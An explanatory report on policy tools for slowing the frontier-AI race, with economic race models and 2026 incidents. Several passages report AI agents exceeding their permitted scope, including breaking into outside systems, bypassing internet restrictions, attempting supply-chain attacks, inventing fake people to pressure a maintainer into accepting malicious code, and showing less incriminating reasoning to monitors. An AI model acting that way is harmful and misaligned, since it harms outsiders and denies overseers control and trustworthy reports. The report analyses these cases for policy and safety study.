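# Evaluation requirements, audits, disclosure rules and antitrust policy as checks on the race to build frontier AI

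## What the race is and which public rules bear on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. In late 2026 the American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot are slightly behind. Each of these companies gains from reaching the next level of capability first but bears only part of the damage that rushing might cause.

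Four kinds of public rule affect the race to build frontier AI. Governments can require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. They can send in independent auditors to check the company's safety claims. They can make the company disclose what it does and what goes wrong, to the public or to the state. They can also enforce antitrust law, which limits acquisitions and agreements between competitors. Antitrust law is far older than AI and was not written with AI safety in mind.

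Events in the summer of 2026 brought these rules into political debate. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know for a week, according to Fortune (2026). In August, OpenAI warned that its next model might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace itself, and the White House secured a voluntary agreement on safety controls from leading companies.

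### Who is racing, and for what

The companies tend to avoid the word "race" in public. The technology columnist Siegler (2026) is impatient with this in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* and lists what they are racing for: artificial general intelligence, AI that improves itself, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. They are also competing for customers and capital.

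A new model wins customers only briefly, and prices keep falling, so AI companies release models often. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, and none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has held the market lead for long. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had launched 44 models in 2026 by 18 November, twelve of them in the previous six weeks, by the count in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

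Anthropic listed on the stock market in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI is still private, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, values it at about $1.25 trillion. He puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at roughly $70 billion, but the two figures don't quite compare. Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI leaves out the share those companies keep, according to an Economist article relayed in Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*. Most of the money goes on computing power. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). That is about 27 times what the company took in over the first nine months of 2026, though the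 payments run over many years.

Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Its revenue over the past year was more than $6.6 million per employee, a figure that the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes from the company's prospectus. That figure gives some idea of what a rival might pay to hire away a good employee.

This race differs from an ordinary product market because the prize is AI that helps to build AI. Hashim and colleagues describe "recursive self-improvement" as the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor on its own. If one developer got there well ahead of the others, its lead might grow by itself. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as putting this at the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. In a later version of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it may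 soon reach its own internal threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It had not found that any current model had crossed that threshold, and it did not expect that it could safely let Claude design new models without meaningful human oversight.

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it, as with factory smoke. An AI developer that cuts a month of testing keeps the extra month of sales, while much of the damage from a mistake falls on others, such as a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. The developer can lose customers, and Anthropic warned investors that people harmed by its models might sue, but a developer has no financial reason to take the hospital's own losses into account. David Hsu of the Wharton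 School, in a comment to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". Anthropic also conceded in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer, as Yeni Şafak reports.

### One model, from chips to customers

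GPT-6 Astra is a useful model to track because OpenAI delayed it publicly. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of what it might do in cyberattacks.

Training compute is the computing power used to train a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, but people also use the term for the chips and data centres. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months.

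Antitrust law can act at this stage, before a model is trained, because few companies own the computing facilities and some of them are also in the race. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, its suppliers and resellers of its models. Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power to SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic has warned investors that cloud providers might favour their own AI products over Claude, including in access to computing capacity, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Merger control, the branch of antitrust that deals with ownership, lets authorities review acquisitions that give one firm control or influence over another. It fits these deals awkwardly because much of the money is rent for computing capacity.

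Developers then train the model. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. In post-training, they refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Much alignment work happens at this stage. Alignment is the set of methods that make a model pursue the goals its developers and users intend, such as staying within the task and not accessing other people's servers without permission.

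Most of what the public knows about Astra's training comes from OpenAI's 1 September post, *Path to Astra* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and used the time to improve the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It delayed some larger runs, meant for later versions of Astra, until 28 August.

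That pause was OpenAI's own decision. If it had agreed with Anthropic and Google that all three would stop, the other half of antitrust law, which governs agreements among competitors, would have applied. This matters because some developers will not slow down alone. thezvi reads the prospectus as ruling out a solo slowdown by Anthropic. In this reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but the rest of Amodei's plan has to bind the whole industry.

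A developer's own staff often start using a model well before the public can. Outsiders see very little of this internal deployment, as Bengio and colleagues note. It carries its own risks. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an OpenAI cybersecurity test that involved no customer. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also introduced an alignment test, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), that a model must pass before staff may use it. A law that requires tests only before public release would not cover this stage.

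The next step is evaluation, which means testing the model for dangerous capabilities or dangerous behaviour. OpenAI compares the results with its safety framework, a published document that sets out how a developer assesses severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. A model reaches the top cyber threshold, "Critical", if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

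Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark of exploit-writing. Because the answers could have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions with human experts, it also produced an attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold. It then strengthened the safeguards until Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick the model, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor.

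OpenAI wrote the threshold itself, ran or arranged the tests, and judged that the safeguards were good enough. A rule on pre-deployment evaluation takes one or more of those decisions away from the developer. In the United States, such rules are still mostly proposals. Siegler reports that by August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had suggested an industry standards body to test them. According to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, bills in Congress would make evaluations mandatory, but none has become law.

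OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a few weeks late. Releasing a model means letting outsiders use it, and a developer can give some outsiders more access than others. The public got a version that refuses advanced cyber work, while a small group of testers could also use the model for that work.

Disclosure rules are relevant here, although companies already publish a lot voluntarily. Astra came with a system card, a long document on how the model performed in safety tests. OpenAI reported in its summary of the card that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. One of the company's monitoring methods relies on that reasoning. OpenAI revised the card six days later, and the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a fuller warning that finding no failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the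 model is reliable in other settings.

Disclosure duties can also apply year-round. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. According to Tam, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

An audit has no fixed place on this path because the auditor examines the company. For example, OpenAI stated, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Readers of the post can only decide whether to believe this, but an auditor with access to non-public information could look at the tests. Illinois will require independent compliance audits every year from 2028, and in November 2026 a report commissioned by California's governor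 recommended independent monitors inside the companies and emergency shutdown orders, as Hashim and colleagues describe.

### Safety effort, speed and the number of competitors

People who argue about "slowing the race" often mean different things by it. A rule can change how much safety work developers do, how fast capability advances, or how many developers compete, and it can change one without affecting the others.

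Safety effort is the staff time, computing power and calendar time that a developer puts into testing, alignment, safeguards and security for a given model. OpenAI now runs automated monitors over all external use in which Astra operates tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. A developer under pressure could drop such monitoring to save money, and customers might never notice.

Speed is how soon a given level of capability exists anywhere, including inside a company. It is easy to confuse with release dates. OpenAI restarted its large training run for later versions of Astra six days before it released the first version, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eleven weeks after that first release. A rule that delays a release may therefore leave the successor's schedule unchanged. Some proposals would limit speed directly. Hashim and colleagues mention a limit on the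 share of computing power that a company may use for research and development, which would slow progress without requiring any extra safety tests.

The number of competitors depends on how the frontier is defined. Parekh describes a race between two competitors, while Amar Ujala counts models from four companies. The research institute Epoch AI, cited by Yeni Şafak, estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by only about four months, so a slightly looser definition would include several more developers, some of them Chinese. Merger control directly affects the number of competitors. The other rules can affect it unintentionally, because an annual audit that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford may be a serious expense for a small one.

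The three also affect one another. Suppose a law requires every developer to spend an extra month testing each model, which increases safety effort across the industry. If developers take the engineers and chips for that month from work on their next model, progress slows too. If they hire more people and rent more chips instead, the next model can still be ready on schedule, but only the companies that can afford the extra people and chips keep up.

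## Why competition makes developers move faster and spend less on safety

Even a monopolist would take some risks at other people's expense, because it would keep the profits and bear only part of the damage. Competition adds a second reason to hurry, because a developer that waits may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. Economists have used mathematical models to study how strong this second reason is, and whether companies that fear the same disaster might hold back without any law, but their results conflict. There is much less evidence about how people and companies actually behave in such a race.

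### Safety as a handicap

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

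A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Between companies, enmity need not involve ill will. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a company may mind losing less simply because coming first brings no great advantage.

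Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. So the runner-up stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

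The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. If its lead, Δ, is smaller than e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e. Otherwise, it chooses full safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.4, and would do so because winning at that level is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get from staying behind. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, although neither the technology nor the lead has changed.

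Luck determines the lead in this model. With two teams whose capabilities may fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 67 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and 83 percent at an enmity of 1. Risk falls when capabilities are more spread out, because leads are then larger. These percentages describe an imaginary race and are not forecasts, but the formula identifies what a policy could try to change. Bova and colleagues use it to study a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If each company pledges half, and values a donated dollar at 60 cents, the effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can then maintain a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2.

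The previous model assumes that teams calculate their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well. A developer that ignores safety works one and a half times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is close and large, reckless developers take over if the risk of a setback is below 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, all developers would do better if they were all careful. Below 33 percent, developers as a group do better by being reckless, but this leaves out effects on the public. When the prize is far off, everyday earnings matter more and careful developers tend to win.

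### The price of a month's delay

Both of these models are about safety effort, and neither estimates how many months a race might save. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds safety effort fixed and models speed. The paper is a preprint by a single economist, and its numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements.

Three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable throughout the period. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the future profits of all three.

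Delay gives safety research more time, so developers know more by the time they reach each dangerous level of capability, but it also means they spend more months at each level with models that could already do harm. Gan adds these two effects on risk together and calls the result the value of a month, meaning the fall in cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) from one more month of delay.

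A racing developer accepts that month only if it cuts hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Under a common rule, which binds all the developers at once, a cut of r is enough. The symbols are these:

- N is the number of developers, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or what a developer loses by getting its money a month later. It is 0.25 percent, which makes 3 percent a year.
- π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Only the commercial leader gets the prize, while each developer keeps a business of its own if there is no catastrophe. Here π is 0.5.
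- κ is the value of a head start. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. At κ = 0.075 a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

The first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent. A racing developer therefore accepts a month of delay only in return for a cut of about 8.3 percent, 33 times the 0.25 percent that is enough under a common rule.

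The formula is easier to understand from one company's point of view. When three developers are level, each has a 33.3 percent chance of the prize, and a one-month head start raises it to 35 percent. The company's chance has improved by a twentieth, and the prize makes up half of its expected payoff, so the head start is worth about 2.5 percent of that payoff. Getting the money a month sooner adds 0.25 percent. The company weighs this 2.75 percent gain against the danger it would avoid by waiting, but waiting alone reduces only the hazard from its own models, which is a third of the industry's total. It will therefore wait alone only if the safety benefit of a month's delay across the whole industry would be worth at least 8.25 percent, three times its own gain from going ahead. If all three must wait together, the whole hazard falls and nobody's chance of the prize changes, so the only loss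 to weigh against the added safety is the 0.25 percent from getting the money later.

In the main scenario, racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The common rule allows only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research, which is close to a halt, while the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. This extends the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 percent. A gentler rule that can add at most a year leaves the risk at 47 percent. The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and gives no weight to anybody else's losses, so in this scenario even three entirely selfish companies would want to slow down if they could bind one another.

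Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, taking both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios and forecasts of AI development. He also assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong the contest for the prize would have to be for companies to race that hard despite that much danger, but it can't show that the contest is strong. If a head start mattered half as much, the same developers would take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk.

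Gan also ran the model with a 25 percent risk at full speed, refitting it so that developers still spend half their computing power on research. The gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and less of it comes from the contest.

| | Assumed risk at full speed: 75% | Assumed risk at full speed: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Hazard cut a racing developer demands for a month's delay | 8.3% | 1.7% |
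| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The last three rows divide the gap in risk between the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others. In the main scenario, if a lottery awards the prize, so that speed no longer helps to win it, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, and the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap. If each developer instead first has to count the whole hazard from its own research, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so a company that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much temptation to take the same risk. The 91 percent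 by itself reflects only the order that makes the contest look most important.

Even 25 percent is higher than many researchers would accept. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent. He replies that his figure should be higher than estimates that don't assume a takeoff at full speed, because his does. That is reasonable, but if the risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes developers choose the assumed speed, so this version of the model doesn't fit the survey medians.

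### Rivals that can answer each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses its speed once. It cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down, or speed up to punish a rival that broke a promise. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, which follows from these assumptions.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting two firms change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. In its model, a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. A firm "races" if it develops at top speed and "paces" if it moves along with the threshold.

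The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the profit it brings. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the threshold moves at half the top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 than if both pace. So when the hazard of racing, suitably averaged, is below 0.5, both firms prefer to race, and permanent pacing is impossible.

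A firm that slows down alone loses more, giving up growth of 1.0, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. When the hazard is above 1.0, a firm would rather slow down even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its own behaviour). Between 0.5 and 1.0, the firms may race or slow down. Both would be better off slowing down, but each will race if it expects the other to race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9, where a slightly more advanced firm could slow down until its rival catches up and then race again. That firm would earn about 1.5 percent less than by racing from the start, which is enough to keep both firms racing.

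In this middle range, firms can restrain themselves without a government because each can threaten to race if the other does. Each firm paces as long as both have paced so far, and if either breaks away, both race from then on. The firm that breaks away gets a head start, but it ends up in a race it likes less than the safe future it gave up. The threat is credible because a firm's best reply to a rival that races is to race too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some conditions on profits and risk, firms starting level at the threshold can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each of them prefers it to a permanent race. They need no contract or regulator, but they need to see what the other is doing, and hidden progress makes restraint harder.

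The firms also have to start holding back in time. If the leader is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up sacrifices too much profit and leaves it exposed to the danger in the meantime, so it keeps racing. The model also has only two firms and assumes that neither cares about harm to outsiders. "Low" risk in the model means low compared with the growth in profits, so a hazard that the public would never accept could easily fall in the range where both companies prefer to race. This is a reason to want a law even if companies are good at restraining each other.

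So the two papers disagree less about how greedy developers are than about how they react to each other. Fear of a renewed race can hold developers back if they can watch each other closely and respond quickly. Otherwise, each has the reasons Gan gives to speed up again.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race game based on the imitation model. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, who played in pairs. Each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

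The player who got further won 100 units of play money but could then lose everything. The chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers' main predictions, which they registered before collecting the data, failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 60 percent (the difference was 0.03 standard deviations). A separate test of players' taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but Fernández Domingos and Han contradict themselves about the direction. A figure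 caption reports more Unsafe play in the two high-risk groups, while their regressions and discussion point to less.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player did so were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the kind of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

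The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect reverses, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

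Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show whether competition made people more reckless than they would have been alone. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no hazard externality. The experiment does provide some evidence that people tend to match a rival's recklessness or caution. Both the race and the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depend on rivals responding to each other. But the players were individuals, nearly half of them from South Africa, who played for about ten rounds, and a company's board may behave quite differently.

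### A dropped promise and several pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it dropped a pledge from version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original pledge, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the result Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

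The executive's explanation is evidence that competition mattered, but it comes from the company that wanted to be free of the promise, and blaming rivals makes a company look better than most other reasons would. Semafor also describes competition as only part of the reasoning. Anthropic preferred flexible responses to a fixed trigger, and a company without rivals might want that too. The episode does show that a voluntary pledge binds a company very little, because the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes too hard to keep. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the first version in September 2023 and, after version 3.0, four more revisions by July 2026.

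In the summer of 2026, both leading American developers slowed down despite the pressure to compete. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

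These decisions rule out the crude theory that competition forces every developer to move at top speed all the time, but they are a poor test of better versions. In Gan's scenario, a developer that arrives two weeks late sees its chance of winning the prize fall from 33.3 to about 32.5 percent, a small loss to accept after a serious accident. Even companies in a fierce race could pause for that long. The 69-month timetable would require far more than a two-week pause, and no developer has tried anything like it alone.

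The pauses partly fit Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which higher risk favours pacing. Companies that had just seen their own agents attack outsiders had good reason to raise their estimate of the risk. But in the middle range, the account also requires each firm to hold back because the other does. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within weeks of each other, but each had its own incident to deal with. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Fear of lawsuits, angry customers or new laws, which a monopolist would share, would explain the pauses just as well.

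OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after reports that it had shelved GPT-6.1. A delayed release doesn't necessarily mean slower progress inside the company, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would have taken more time if Anthropic and Google had not been about to release their own models. Companies also don't usually announce that they cut tests short because a rival was close, so the public record documents their restraint more fully than their haste.

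## What alignment methods leave undecided about deployment

The race models in the previous section treat safety as a property that a developer builds into its AI. Armstrong and colleagues, for example, give the winner's AI a single safety level that nothing after the race can change. In practice, many users run the same model with different tools, permissions and safeguards, so it can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another (the deployment-context problem). Alignment training shapes how a model tends to behave, but it doesn't determine who will use the model, which computers it can reach or whether anyone monitors its use. Governments therefore can't make releases safe by funding alignment research alone, and they still have reason to address the race.

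### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the argument its best-known form in March 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing emails, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment. The text is ordinary office prose, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To be sure of never helping a phisher, a model would have to refuse to write emails, including legitimate ones. More alignment training wouldn't help, because the model lacks the information to tell which requests to refuse.

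Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They think a company that can review hundreds of queries from one account will spot abuse more easily than a model that evaluates each query alone. They allow some exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce sexual imagery of children, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also say the argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse.

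*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objects to the blanket claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's title. It argues that some safety measures work best inside the model and others in the surrounding system, and that developers have to work out which is which. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions to their claim, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already turned a similar idea into a plan for testing. They borrowed the idea from safety engineering, where checking each part separately is not enough for complex systems in which people and software interact freely. They call tests of a model's capabilities "critical, but insufficient" and propose testing at three levels, which they illustrate with misinformation. Testers can measure how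 often a model makes false statements, then study whether people who use a particular product believe those statements, which may depend on how clearly the product labels them. Finally, testers can look for effects on society, which depend partly on whether people have trustworthy sources to check against.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, similarly defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe "within a particular training or deployment context". A developer that gives the same model internet access would need a new argument.

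### Tests with the safeguards off

While measuring the hacking skills of seven models on simulated computer networks, AISI found out in July 2026 how much the context can matter (*Incident Report*, 2026). To see the most the models could do, it gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations.

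| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm. The agent was trying to solve the exercise, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

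The set-up had made this more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

The 21 percent figure is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Because every run had internet access and the filters turned off, the test can't show how much either condition contributed. Internet access was clearly necessary, however, because no agent could have contacted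 the maintainer without it.

The table also counts against the strongest reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's title. All seven models worked under the same permissive conditions, and five of them did not behave this way. Some of those five may have lacked the skill, but a difference this large suggests that the model matters as well as its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing argument doesn't explain the behaviour either, because the agent that invented fake people had information about what it was using them for.

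Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude received false information about its surroundings. Its instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions. A model that avoids attacking other people's servers may still attack one if its operator has told it that the server is simulated. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as serious.

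AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges critics' complaint that researchers in earlier safety tests found alarming behaviour by deliberately searching for it. The complaint doesn't apply to the July incident, which AISI found by accident while measuring something else, but it is a fair objection to many staged tests. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) try to answer it by varying 12 features of a model's environment and estimating how much each one changes the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. Such an estimate is more useful to someone deploying a model than a single shocking example, because it can show which conditions to avoid.

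The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected nearly 700 real-world cases of AI systems misbehaving between October and March, according to TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026). Some systems had deleted emails or files without permission. Cases rose fivefold over the period, but the number of people using AI agents may have risen a lot too, so the increase doesn't show that the average agent got worse.

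### From a working method to a safe deployment

An alignment method that works in the laboratory can still fail to prevent harm. It may not work under new conditions, the developer may decide not to use it, or the person in charge of the model may want something harmful.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model's good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. In one simulation of 54,218 tasks, reviewers flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times, compared with 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In the same simulation, however, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In a different set of simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's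 previous models. Astra may behave better at ordinary office work and worse in situations where it has opportunities to hack, so a customer can't tell which model is safer without knowing what the model will be used for.

A model that fails less often can still be just as dangerous if each failure can do more damage, which is why OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra.

Monitoring shows the problem of adoption most clearly. AISI had no system watching its July test as it ran, and noticed the trouble only when general security software flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It has no market share to lose, so competition can't be the only reason people skip precautions. Companies are prone to the same human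 failings and also have rivals that may release first. They are most likely to skip methods that take time or computing power without making the product noticeably better.

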